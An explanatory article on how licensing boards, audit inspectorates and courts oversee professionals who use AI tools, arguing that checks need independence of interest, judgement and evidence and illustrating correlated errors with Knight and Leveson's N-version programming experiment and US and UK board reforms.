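# Whether professional oversight bodies can independently check professionals who use AI tools

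## What do professional oversight bodies do, and how has AI entered the work they check?

A professional oversight body is an organisation with power to license, inspect or discipline members of a profession, or to judge their work. Examples include medical boards, bar regulators, audit inspectorates, financial supervisors, and courts when they hear cases about a professional's conduct. These bodies exist largely because clients cannot easily judge the work they pay for. A patient can tell that an operation failed, but usually not whether the surgeon was careless. An investor who reads a company's accounts never sees the audit work behind them.

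### The four jobs of oversight

Oversight bodies admit people to the profession, set its standards, inspect its work and discipline its members. Few of them do all four.

Admission means deciding who may practise. In the United States, each state has at least one medical board, which licenses doctors once they have completed the required schooling, examinations and supervised training. In audit, the applicant is usually a firm. Any firm that wants to audit a company on Canada's public markets must register with the Canadian Public Accountability Board (CPAB), whose staff review the firm's structure, quality controls and experience. The register held 235 firms in 2025, according to CPAB's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

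Some standards are written down. The code of conduct of the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, requires solicitors to give competent service and put only properly arguable points to a court. But much of what a professional owes a client is not in any code. The standard of care, the level of skill against which a tribunal judges a professional's conduct, is often based on what competent colleagues would have done.

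Inspection means examining work without waiting for a complaint. Audit inspectorates such as CPAB and the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) read the working papers behind finished audits. Financial supervisors such as the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority examine the books, models and controls of banks and insurers. They mostly supervise firms, whereas a medical board supervises individuals.

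Licensing boards and separate tribunals discipline professionals, and courts do part of this work. Judges hear negligence claims against professionals of every kind, but they have more direct powers over lawyers. They can order a lawyer to pay wasted costs, treat false material as contempt, or refer the lawyer to the regulator.

Some of these bodies are themselves overseen by another body. The UK's Professional Standards Authority reviews the health regulators, and the Legal Services Board oversees the SRA. The US Securities and Exchange Commission approves the PCAOB's budget. According to Cornerstone Research's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*, the commission approved the budget again despite a proposal in Congress to abolish the board.

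### From complaint to sanction

A complaint can start with a firm reporting itself, as happened in a recent English case. In *Cork and another v Smith* (2026), the judge publicly admonished the law firm Pinsent Masons after a junior solicitor used AI to draft two misleading letters in an insolvency application. The firm apologised to the court and reported itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), according to The Global Legal Post's *SRA issues AI hallucination warning after 42 reports of potential misuse*.

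SRA staff generally start by asking whether the reported facts, if true, could amount to a serious breach of the rules, and many reports end at that point. If the staff open an investigation, they ask for the file, question the solicitor and the firm, and set out allegations that the solicitor can answer. The SRA can then close the matter, issue a rebuke or impose a fine within its limits. It takes the most serious cases to the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, a separate body that hears the evidence and can fine, suspend or strike off the solicitor. The solicitor may appeal to the High Court.

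Every step on that route comes after somebody has noticed a problem and reported it to the regulator. In the Pinsent Masons case, the firm reported it.

### Waiting for complaints and going to look

Oversight bodies in medicine and law rely mainly on complaints. According to the Law Gazette, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026. The SRA's August 2026 warning notice, *Misuse of AI*, mentions reports of AI errors in legal work from senior judges and from solicitors who reported themselves.

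Working this way costs little and directs investigators to cases where someone has already seen harm. But the figure of 42 includes only suspected misuse that someone noticed and reported, and the number of unnoticed cases can't be inferred from it. A client whose solicitor missed the best argument, or a patient whose doctor never considered the right disease, may have no reason to complain.

By contrast, the audit regulator CPAB inspects every firm with 100 or more public-company clients each year, firms with 50 to 99 at least every two years, and the rest according to risk. In 2025 it inspected 120 audit files and made significant findings in 27, or 23%. The rate was 16% at the four largest firms and 48% at the firms that CPAB does not inspect every year. A significant finding means that the auditor fell short of professional standards and must do more work to support its opinion or make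 major changes to its approach. CPAB expects the firm to fix the file before the client's next quarterly report, and to have the accounts corrected if the extra work reveals a material error.

Inspectors in other countries find problems at a similar or higher rate, though they do not all count them the same way. In the latest survey by the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR), 35% of the audits inspected in 2025 had at least one finding, compared with 26% in 2022 and 47% in 2014 (Ho, *Global Audit Regulators Report Slight Rise in Inspection Findings in 2025 Survey*).

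Complaints would probably not reveal most of these failings, because hardly anyone outside the audit firm sees the file. But inspections cover only a small share of audits. CPAB inspected 120 files, or about one for every seventy of the roughly 8,500 companies under audit, and inspectors do not read any file in full. They also deliberately choose riskier audits, so the 23% figure can't be used to estimate how often Canadian audits fail.

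The PCAOB follows a similar timetable, inspecting firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller ones every three years, as Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* explains. Its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, said in June 2026 that a non-statistical sample of audits gives an incomplete view of how a firm works. CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections* describes the plan to make firms' quality control systems the main focus instead. That may well reveal more about a firm as a whole, but inspectors would spend less time on the individual audits where errors occur.

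Some regulators that rely on complaints also want to look for problems themselves. The SRA published an independent review by the law firm Jenner & Block of how it handled events before it intervened in PM Law Group in February 2026. Sarah Rapson, the SRA's chief executive, responded that the findings "accelerate the need to shift away from a reactive, enforcement-led model".

### What professionals now use AI for

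The best figures for medicine come from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which covered 1,692 US doctors in January and February 2026. Its headline finding is that over 80% of doctors use AI at work, but that figure (81%) includes the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offers. In the detailed results, 72% had incorporated at least one AI application into their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023.

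Much of doctors' AI use is for paperwork. Thirty per cent of doctors use AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% use it for billing codes, charts or visit notes. Only 17% use it to assist with diagnosis. The most common use is summarising medical research and standards of care, which 39% of doctors do, three times as many as in 2024. A tool used this way shapes what doctors think competent practice requires, and medical boards later judge them on whether they practised competently.

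Figures on lawyers' use of AI come from trade publishers and vary with the question asked. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) is based on answers from more than 700 lawyers. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) puts weekly use among law-firm attorneys at 70%. The share using AI three or more times a week rose from 27% to 47% in a year. The main uses are legal research, correspondence, and drafting and summarising documents. A year earlier, only 12% of small English firms had tried generative AI, according to SRA research reported in New Law Journal's *Small firms call for tech clarity as AI looms* (2025).

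Evidence on audit is thinner. IT Brief New Zealand's *Audit firms embed AI while tightening validation controls* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,000 audit and accounting professionals, 66% of whom said that AI was part of their firm's strategy, in wide use for some functions, or in a pilot. This is a broad definition of adoption, and the survey's sponsor, Caseware, sells audit software. The evidence on how auditors use AI is clearer. IFIAR's 2026 technology report lists risk assessment and the search for unusual transactions, and warns of auditors accepting a tool's output without enough scepticism, according to the summary in Acts Online's *IFIAR* (2026). Participants at roundtables held by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board said that auditors also use AI to check that the figures in financial statements agree with one another and with their sources, and to look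 up their own firm's methodology (IAASB, 2026). They expected AI agents eventually to run audits from end to end under human oversight. The UK's audit regulator has already issued guidance for firms that are adopting such agents "at pace", according to the Financial Reporting Council's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026).

In finance, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 81% of the firms it surveyed were adopting AI at some level and 52% were adopting agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. Firms use AI most for automating internal processes, while 57% use or are piloting it for fraud detection and 54% for modelling credit risk. The sample had more young technology companies (203) than traditional institutions (149), which probably raises the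 totals. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites two earlier British figures for AI adoption: 21% of firms in finance and real estate in a general business survey from early 2025, and around 75% in a 2024 survey by the financial regulators. Larger firms adopt AI at more than twice the rate of small ones, so a survey with a larger share of them will give a much higher figure.

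Oversight bodies are further behind in adopting AI. Of the 130 financial authorities in the Cambridge survey, 48% were still exploring AI or were not engaged with it, 33% were running pilots and 18% were scaling up. Regulators and firms that use AI often buy from the same supplier. OpenAI, the most common provider of underlying models, was used by 76% of industry respondents and 48% of regulators. The SRA has been looking at commercial legal AI tools to help with a surge in complaints, according to *SRA Eyes Legal AI Tools To Tackle Surge In Complaints* (Taddia, 2026).

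### The professional remains responsible

Most regulators have responded to AI with the rule that whoever uses the tool answers for the result. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the US medical boards, adopted an early and full statement of this rule in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). Medical boards regulate doctors, not tools, so under the policy "the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should answer for any harm. A doctor who follows an AI recommendation must be able to give a reason for doing so, and following it without one may breach the standard of care even if the patient does well. A doctor who rejects the recommendation should record why. Even when nobody can trace how a system reached its output, the doctor must offer a reasonable interpretation of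 it and explain why following or ignoring it met the standard of care.

Regulators in other professions take a similar position. The SRA says solicitors remain accountable for their work however they prepare it, and CPAB expects audit firms to remain responsible for the judgments in their audits. The Council on Licensure, Enforcement and Regulation (CLEAR), an international association of professional regulators, adopted its *Principles for Ethical and Effective AI in Professional Regulation* at its 2024 conference and released them in 2025. The principles require that a human or organisation be clearly responsible for any AI-driven action.

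Agreement is weaker in finance. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the regulated institution, their most common answer, but only 18% of industry respondents did. Industry respondents more often preferred to decide case by case. Opaque tools also make the rule somewhat harder to apply. *Regulating in a Digital Age* (Adams and Leslie, 2026), a study of Canadian regulators, points to the difficulty of holding a person responsible for an output nobody can explain.

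The rule is still useful because it stops professionals from blaming the software and gives everyone who uses AI a reason to check its output. The strength of that reason depends on the odds of getting caught. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a lawyer saves £100 of time by not checking a list of citations, that one such list in fifty contains a false case, and that a sanction would cost the lawyer £20,000. If somebody notices half of the false cases, skipping the check carries an expected penalty of £200, and a lawyer who cared only about money would check. If somebody notices one in twenty, the expected penalty falls to £20 and the same lawyer would skip the check. The responsibility rule determines who pays the penalty, but it doesn't directly change the chance that anyone notices a false case.

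Regulators have tried to raise that chance by adding duties. The FSMB wants doctors to document their reasons, and CLEAR wants licensees to keep logs of their AI tools. These records help an investigator who has already opened a case. But the professional writes the reasons, sometimes with the same tool's help, and in a complaint-led system nobody reads them until someone complains.

Incentives also don't help when a professional checks in good faith and still misses the error. A doctor who reads an AI summary carefully and finds it convincing has done what the rule asks. If the summary is wrong in a way that would convince most doctors, holding the doctor accountable doesn't make the patient safer. Somebody else then has to catch the mistake. Whether they succeed depends on what they stand to gain or lose by finding it, whether they would have made the same mistake themselves, and whether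 they can get facts that the doctor did not supply.

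## Why does a check need independence?

An overseer can be independent of the people it oversees in three ways. It has independence of interest if it neither gains nor loses from what it finds about them. It has independence of judgement if it does not tend to make the same mistakes they do, and independence of evidence if it can obtain facts that they did not select, write or generate.

An overseer can have two of these and still be a poor check because it lacks the third. Conflict-of-interest rules cover only interest.

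### Three checks that failed

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must have a private auditor measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state's pollution regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the auditors' readings with unannounced repeat measurements at the same places. In 29% of cases, the auditor had falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Audits often sold for less than it cost to take the readings, so some auditors probably never took them.

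The researchers then changed the arrangement for half of the 473 factories in a two-year experiment. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool, and had a random fifth of readings repeated. In the second year they also tied pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the factories cut their emissions. Auditors who worked in both groups reported more truthfully at the factories under the new arrangement than at the others, so they had the skill to measure pollution but had lacked independence of interest. Because the four changes were made together, the experiment can't separate the effect of cutting the financial tie from that of the repeat measurements.

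The regulator in the same scheme had no obvious stake in false reports, and it penalised factories fairly often when it had evidence against them. Its officials thought the auditors' reports were inaccurate and gave them little more than a formal review. But knowing that the reports were generally unreliable did not tell officials which factories were over the limit. For that they needed independent evidence, meaning readings from someone other than the factory's own auditor.

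Reviewers in an American terrorism case failed to judge the evidence independently. After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Spanish evidence to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second FBI examiner confirmed the match, and so did a court-appointed expert, who presumably had little to gain by agreeing with the FBI. Mayfield had spent two weeks in custody when Spanish police identified an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, as the source of the print.

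The US Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, investigated the error in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). It concluded that the examiners' lack of access to the original evidence had not contributed to the error. The review documents differences between the Madrid print and Mayfield's that were visible even before the FBI had Daoud's prints. It also supported blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know the first one's answer. But according to a summary by NIST, the US standards agency, the inspector general did not find compelling evidence that the FBI's existing verification procedure had introduced bias. The second and third examiners may simply have found the same resemblance convincing.

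### No one should judge their own cause

The legal tradition is mainly about conflicts of interest. *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (Vermeule, 2012) traces the maxim that no one should be judge in their own cause from the Roman law of Justinian's Code to the modern US Supreme Court. Thomas Hobbes argued that a judge who stands to profit from one side's victory has taken a bribe, even if an unavoidable one. James Madison later applied the maxim to legislatures, where a majority can vote for laws that favour itself.

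The leading English precedent concerns a medical licensing body. In the early 1600s the College of Physicians had the power to license doctors in London. Thomas Bonham, who had a Cambridge medical degree, practised there without its licence, and the college's four censors fined him £5 and later had him imprisoned. Bonham sued for false imprisonment and won. In *Dr. Bonham's Case* (1610), Chief Justice Edward Coke wrote that the censors "cannot be Judges, Ministers, and parties", because they would receive half of any fine they imposed.

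Coke also held that the fines belonged to the king, which would have removed that financial stake. But the censors would still have been college members deciding who could compete with them, and they would still have examined Bonham by the college's own idea of good medicine.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires auditors to be independent both in fact and in appearance. Independence in fact is a state of mind, which nobody else can observe directly. So under the SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* (2000), auditors also don't count as independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that they could not judge impartially. Appearance matters because audits are supposed to give investors confidence, and accurate accounts don't do that if investors suspect the auditor of favoring the company.

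The SEC's main worry in 2000 was consulting. Consulting and similar services grew from 13% of the largest accounting firms' revenue in 1981 to about half by the end of the 1990s, and some of that money came from companies whose accounts the same firms audited. The SEC barred auditors from providing certain services to these clients but did not ban consulting altogether. The SEC (2022) still described the general test as the heart of the rule. The debate now includes newer kinds of stake. Cohn (2026), in *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence*, reported that in August 2026 the American accountants' professional body was considering how private equity and technology affect its independence rules.

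An auditor can pass both parts of the SEC's test and still make the same mistake as the client. Suppose an auditor owns no shares in a company and sells it no consulting, but learned to value pension liabilities from the same textbook as the company's finance director. If the textbook method is wrong, both will accept the wrong figure.

### How often both are wrong

Suppose a professional and a checker separately answer the same yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, and the checker objects whenever their answers differ. An error then goes undetected only if both are wrong, which is why shared mistakes matter.

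Score each case 1 if the professional gets it wrong and 0 if not, and do the same for the checker. The average of the professional's scores is the professional's error rate, p1. Their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is √(p1(1−p1)). The checker's scores have average p2 and standard deviation √(p2(1−p2)). If you multiply the two scores for each case, you get 1 only where both are wrong, so the average of these products is the probability that both are wrong. Subtracting p1·p2 from it gives the covariance, and dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the error correlation, r. Rearranged, this is:

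P(both wrong) = p1·p2 + r·√(p1(1−p1))·√(p2(1−p2))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies the same formula to pairs of AI models, whose errors also overlap more than they would by chance.

The product p1·p2 is the overlap that would occur by coincidence. The rest of the formula is the extra overlap from the two tending to go wrong on the same cases, and it disappears when r is 0. The formula doesn't account for motives, so r rises whether an auditor knowingly passes a false figure to keep the client, honestly believes the figure, or sees only the client's version of the facts.

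The overlap also has an upper limit, min(p1, p2), because two people can't both be wrong more often than the more accurate of them is wrong. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both are wrong in 0.5% of cases if their errors are unrelated, and in at most 5%, ten times as often, if their errors coincide as much as possible. r can therefore reach 1 only if the two error rates are equal. For 10% and 5%, it can reach at most about 0.69.

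Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a professional errs in 10% of cases, a checker from the same profession errs in 5%, and their errors are correlated at r = 0.5. Both would err together by coincidence in 0.5% of cases, and the correlation adds another 3.3%, so the checker misses errors in about 3.8% of cases, or 38% of the professional's errors. An outsider who errs in 20% of cases, but with r = 0, misses errors in only 2% of cases, or 20% of the professional's errors. The outsider misses about half as many errors as the peer despite being wrong four times as often. The peer does better than the outsider only if the peer's r is below about 0.23.

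But the outsider also objects to a lot of good work. In 1,000 cases, the professional makes 100 errors. The peer catches 62 of them and raises 12 false alarms, while the outsider catches 80 and raises 180 false alarms. The outsider therefore raises more than nine extra false alarms for each extra error caught. That may be worthwhile if the error is a missed cancer and a false alarm means a second look at a scan, but it isn't if the error is a wrong billing code and a false alarm means months of investigation for a doctor who did nothing wrong.

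Correlation also weakens a check more when errors are rare. With r = 0.3, the peer in this example would miss about 25% of the professional's errors if the professional is wrong in 10% of cases, but about 70% if the professional is wrong in 1%.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers have tested whether people who work separately make unrelated mistakes. In N-version programming, several programmers or teams each write a program from the same specification. The system runs all the programs and uses the answer that the majority give. If each program fails once in a thousand runs and the failures are unrelated, a given pair will fail together about once in a million runs.

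*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in California each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same faults in all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those from a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

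Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two cases. Programs from Virginia often failed on the same cases as programs from California, so the overlap wasn't due to classmates thinking alike.

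The correlation between a checker's errors and another party's can be well below 1 even when the checker is wrong every time the other party is. For example, a program from Virginia failed 323 times, and one from California failed 936 times, including in all 323 cases where the Virginia program failed. If the failures had been unrelated, they would probably not have coincided even once. Yet r for this pair is only about 0.59, because the programs' different failure rates limit how high it can be.

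Some of the shared faults came from gaps in understanding. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Even the most experienced real-time programmer wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

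Knight and Leveson offered two possible explanations. Some parts of a problem may be hard for everybody, or testing may remove random slips and leave behind the misconceptions that people typically share. If the second is right, good professional training could similarly reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones more alike.

Supporters of N-version programming objected strongly to the experiment. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that it used a small problem and a casual development process, and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. In a later UCLA study, programmers removed 82 faults before their programs were accepted, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

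Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults doesn't measure whether programs fail together, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. They found no test of independence in the UCLA study. They also cited a follow-up led by NASA, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 cases and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Kelly, one of the critics, took part in the follow-up, so its result is hard to attribute to Knight and Leveson's methods.

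Joseph had another objection, which matters more for professional oversight than it did for software. When two programs give different wrong answers, their disagreement is still a warning. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which can't produce the right answer has failed anyway, which is fair for an aircraft in flight. But a medical board that sees two conflicting diagnoses knows it has something to investigate, even if neither is right. Where there are many ways to be wrong, counting every case in which both answers are wrong overstates how many errors go unnoticed.

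Correlated checks were still useful in the experiment, and the paper reporting it never said otherwise. A single program failed on about 700 cases in a million on average, while a majority of three failed on about 40. If the failures had been unrelated, the figure would have been about one. Lyu still called the correlation of faults a debatable topic in a later paper with Cai and Vouk, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments could not justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the question has practical interest again now that AI has made it cheap to write many versions of a program.

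### The case for insiders

The best argument against independence is that people outside a field often can't see its errors. Vermeule calls the old maxim that no one should judge their own case a half-truth, because impartiality competes with other things that institutions need, above all expertise. In a complex field, people with close ties to it usually know things that nobody else does, and people with a stake in a decision have the strongest reason to find out the facts. Impartiality also costs money. In the early rounds of local tennis tournaments, players call their own lines because referees for every match would be too expensive.

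The US Supreme Court accepted an argument of this kind in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a challenge to a state medical board that investigated doctors, had charges brought against them and then judged the charges. The court held that combining these functions did not in itself create an unconstitutional risk of bias. As Vermeule reads the case, strictly separating them would have sacrificed too much expertise for the sake of impartiality.

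That dispute was about interest. The trade-off is sharper for judgement, because the training that lets an overseer recognise a mistake may also have taught the overseer to make it. The formula at first seems to favour the outsider. When r is 0, the share of errors a checker misses equals the checker's own error rate, so even an unskilled outsider catches more than the peer in the example if the outsider errs in less than 38% of cases.

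However, an r of 0 is hard to achieve, even for an outsider. Suppose that the professional and the outsider never err on half of all cases because those cases are easy. On the hard half, the professional errs in 20% of cases and the outsider in 40%, and their errors are independent. Their overall error rates are still 10% and 20%, but both are wrong in 4% of all cases. The outsider therefore misses 40% of the professional's errors, slightly more than the peer does, even though they share no training and r is only 0.17.

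Outsiders who feel unqualified may also defer to the professional. If the original outsider accepted the professional's answer in a random half of cases, the outsider's error rate would fall from 20% to 15% and the false alarms would halve, but the share of the professional's errors that the outsider misses would rise from 20% to 60%. An outsider who always deferred would have the professional's error rate of 10%, with r = 1, and would catch none of the professional's errors.

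An oversight body might have a peer confirm each of the outsider's objections, hoping to catch the errors the outsider notices without the false alarms. This nearly eliminates the false alarms, but it misses more errors than the peer would alone, because both people must now notice an error for it to be caught. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases, 100 of which the professional gets wrong. Its last row assumes that the peer and the outsider do not influence each other and have no further tendency to err on the same cases.

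| Checker | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer (r = 0.5) | 62 | 38 | 12 |
| Outsider (r = 0) | 80 | 20 | 180 |
| Outsider who finds the same cases hard | 60 | 40 | 160 |
| Outsider who defers half the time | 40 | 60 | 90 |
| Outsider, with a peer confirming each objection | 50 | 50 | 2 |

The objection from expertise is strong against outsiders who know too little to disagree with a professional, which matters for any board that adds members from outside the profession. It is much weaker against skilled people who trained elsewhere. A checker with the peer's 5% error rate and an r of 0.1 would miss only about 12% of the professional's errors and raise 38 false alarms. Such people may be scarce, but they exist. The Spanish police who corrected the FBI in the Mayfield case were also fingerprint specialists, but they worked in a different institution and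 had a set of prints that the FBI did not have.

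## Who runs the oversight bodies, and does adding outsiders help?

Most American licensing boards consist mainly of people from the profession they regulate. Britain used to regulate doctors and lawyers in much the same way, until scandals and complaints led the government to bring in outsiders. The two countries offer some evidence on whether outsiders improve oversight, but it is harder to interpret than it first appears.

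### Who sits on American boards

For *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017), the law professor Rebecca Haw Allensworth read the state statutes that create licensing boards and found 1,790 boards, for occupations ranging from medicine to hearing-aid sales. She counted a board as dominated by its profession if the statute gave most of the seats to people with a licence that the board itself issues. If a board licensed both dentists and dental hygienists, both counted toward that majority. A physician on an acupuncture board did not count, and neither did a member whose seat required only "experience" in the field.

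By this measure, the professions controlled 1,515 boards, or 85%. A single licensed occupation held the majority on 1,239 boards, or 69%. This stricter measure excludes, for example, a board with four vets, one veterinary technician and three members of the public.

The survey covers only boards created by statute, so it leaves out state bar associations. Allensworth and Gallagher (2025) write in *Doctors Playing Lawyers* that lawyers have, if anything, more control over their own discipline than doctors do. They found only one state, Rhode Island, whose statute doesn't give medical professionals a majority on the medical board.

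Professionals often have more control in practice than the statutes give them. Allensworth read hundreds of sets of minutes from more than 80 boards and found that seats for lay members were disproportionately vacant. Maine's board for radiologic technologists, for example, had nine seats by law, four of them for licensees. Five seats were vacant, and three of the four sitting members were licensees. Lay members also missed meetings. Physician assistants have four of the nine seats on the Massachusetts board that regulates them, but they were the majority at 84% of its meetings from 2014 on.

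Some lay members can't vote on everything. The lay member of South Carolina's dentistry board has no vote on licensing examinations. Other statutes set a minimum number of professionals and no maximum. Hawaii's real estate commission must have at least four brokers among its nine members, and seven were brokers. Nearly all of the practices Allensworth found give professionals more control, but she could read only what boards had put online, so we can't tell from her examples how common these practices are.

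Congress chose a different design for audit in 2002, when it gave accountants only two of the five seats on the new PCAOB.

### The teeth-whitening case

A dispute over teeth whitening made practitioners' control of oversight bodies a legal problem for the states. JD Supra reported that North Carolina's dental board sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists to stop offering the service. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, accused the board of illegally shutting out its members' competitors. The board replied that it was a state agency and therefore immune from antitrust law.

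In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the board. According to NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, private parties share a state's antitrust immunity only if the state has clearly expressed a policy that permits the restriction on competition and actively supervises the people who impose it. The court held that a board needs this supervision if a controlling number of its decision-makers are "active market participants" in the occupation it regulates.

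States could keep their antitrust immunity either by supervising their boards or by giving practitioners fewer seats. Some governors and legislatures soon set up new supervision, and a few states considered changing who sits on boards, according to NASBA's *The US Supreme Court's Decision in NC Dental Board* (2015). NASBA, which represents the state accountancy boards, warned against "knee-jerk reactions". By 2017, plaintiffs had filed more than a dozen antitrust suits against licensing boards.

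Pacific Legal Foundation's *Guardians or Gatekeepers?* found that ten years after the ruling, practising dentists and other active market participants still held at least 60% of dental board seats in every state. No state had changed its law to reduce their control, according to the foundation's *State licensing boards continue to ignore Supreme Court's decade-old antitrust warning*. Georgia, Michigan and North Dakota had added industry members, Texas had cut public seats, and eight states required the governor to choose dental members from lists supplied by dental associations.

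The foundation campaigns against licensing restrictions, but its count of seats is easy to check against the statutes. The John Locke Foundation, a think tank in North Carolina, says many states have significantly restructured their licensing systems since the ruling. Both accounts can be true, because a state can add a supervisor without changing who sits on the board.

The ruling also does little about lenient discipline. Antitrust law protects competition, so it gives a remedy to a teeth whitener whom the board shuts out of the market, and perhaps one day to a company whose AI competes with doctors, but not to a patient harmed by a doctor who should have lost their licence.

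### Good hearts and missing facts

Allensworth then attended hundreds of hours of board meetings and interviewed more than 180 people involved in regulating 28 professions, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn't Work*. In *The Licensing Racket*, Allensworth (2025) concludes that boards are much tougher on outsiders who want to enter a profession than on members who do harm. Cosmetology boards tried to bring African-style hair braiding under their control, which reduced the number of licensed braiders and raised prices. Yet boards often protected the careers of what she calls "manifestly dangerous and incompetent providers". Many of those providers could no longer work for leading hospitals or take private insurance, so they ended up treating people who were poor, addicted or in prison.

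Allensworth and Gallagher describe a July 2019 hearing at which Tennessee's medical board considered the licence of Michael Lapaglia, who had pleaded guilty to federal charges of drug trafficking and health care fraud. He had sold prescriptions for cash while on probation with the same board over an earlier drug case. Two of the three panel members were practising doctors. The newest member led the deliberations on the second day of the job, after a two-hour orientation, and nobody had supplied a copy of the rules the panel had to apply. This member said, "I saw someone who has a good heart." The panel gave Lapaglia his licence back with fewer restrictions than he'd had when he started selling the prescriptions.

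Public records showed that North Carolina's medical board had once brought charges against Lapaglia and that a federal appeals court had condemned a forced search he performed on a suspect for the police, but nobody told the panel about either.

The panel needed independent evidence at least as much as independent members. Sympathy for a colleague probably influenced its decision, but a lay member would have been missing the same facts and might have been just as moved by a doctor who talked about overcoming addiction.

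The result wasn't unusual for Tennessee. Between 2016 and 2020, the board found that 79 doctors had prescribed controlled drugs improperly, and it let 52 of them keep practising.

### Who pays and who advises

Most American boards get most or all of their money from licence fees, so board members who vote for more investigators may be voting to raise their own and their colleagues' fees. Allensworth and Gallagher argue that this keeps budgets small, so boards wait for complaints and then settle cases they can't afford to try. In a settlement, the professional negotiates both the penalty and the facts in the published order.

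Funding a medical board through doctors' fees creates a weaker conflict of interest than the one in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, because a doctor can't move to a more lenient board or refuse to pay. Doctors' fees also fund Britain's medical regulator, the General Medical Council (GMC). This suggests that who controls the budget matters more than who pays into it.

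Boards also depend on professionals for advice. A consultant from the profession typically reads each complaint first and decides whether it describes improper practice. After an investigation, another consultant, or a panel of mostly professionals, decides whether to bring charges. About 2% of complaints against doctors lead to public discipline. Many complaints no doubt deserve to be closed, but Georgia's state auditors found that the medical board there sent private letters about eight times as often as it took public action.

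Lay members can't correct mistakes made at these earlier stages, because they never see the cases. If the consultant misses 38 of every 100 errors, as the peer in the earlier example did, even a perfect panel would catch at most 62.

At the hearing, the panel may need an expert witness to explain what a competent professional would have done. The expert is usually from the same profession, and studies of malpractice cases have found that professionals are reluctant to testify against their peers. Even a board with a majority of lay members could therefore get most of its technical evidence from insiders.

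### Britain after Shipman

For about 150 years after it was founded in 1858, the GMC was a body of doctors who regulated doctors. It wrote the rules and judged the doctors accused of breaking them. A series of scandals damaged its reputation. The worst involved Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered hundreds of his patients. The GMC struck him off only after a court had sentenced him to life in prison.

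Janet Smith, the judge who led the Shipman Inquiry, found in her 2004 report on medical regulation that the General Medical Council put fairness to doctors ahead of patient safety wherever its procedures left room for discretion. She recommended clear standards for every stage of a case and an independent body to judge the most serious ones.

According to Allensworth and Gallagher, the government and the GMC later changed almost every part of the system. Doctors used to elect members of the GMC's council. Now the Privy Council, a formal body of government advisers, appoints them after an open competition, and lay people hold half the seats. When an investigation ends, one medical and one lay case examiner must agree on what to do next. If they think the case is serious enough, it goes to the Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service. The GMC funds this service and presents the case against the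 doctor, but its members and officers can't sit on the tribunal.

A tribunal panel normally has three members: a doctor, a lay member and a chair who is usually a lawyer. In the six months before the first Covid lockdown, 71% of panels had a majority of non-doctors. Panel members apply for the work, receive pay and training, and must follow detailed public guidance on sanctions. An appeal court can overturn a decision that misapplies this guidance.

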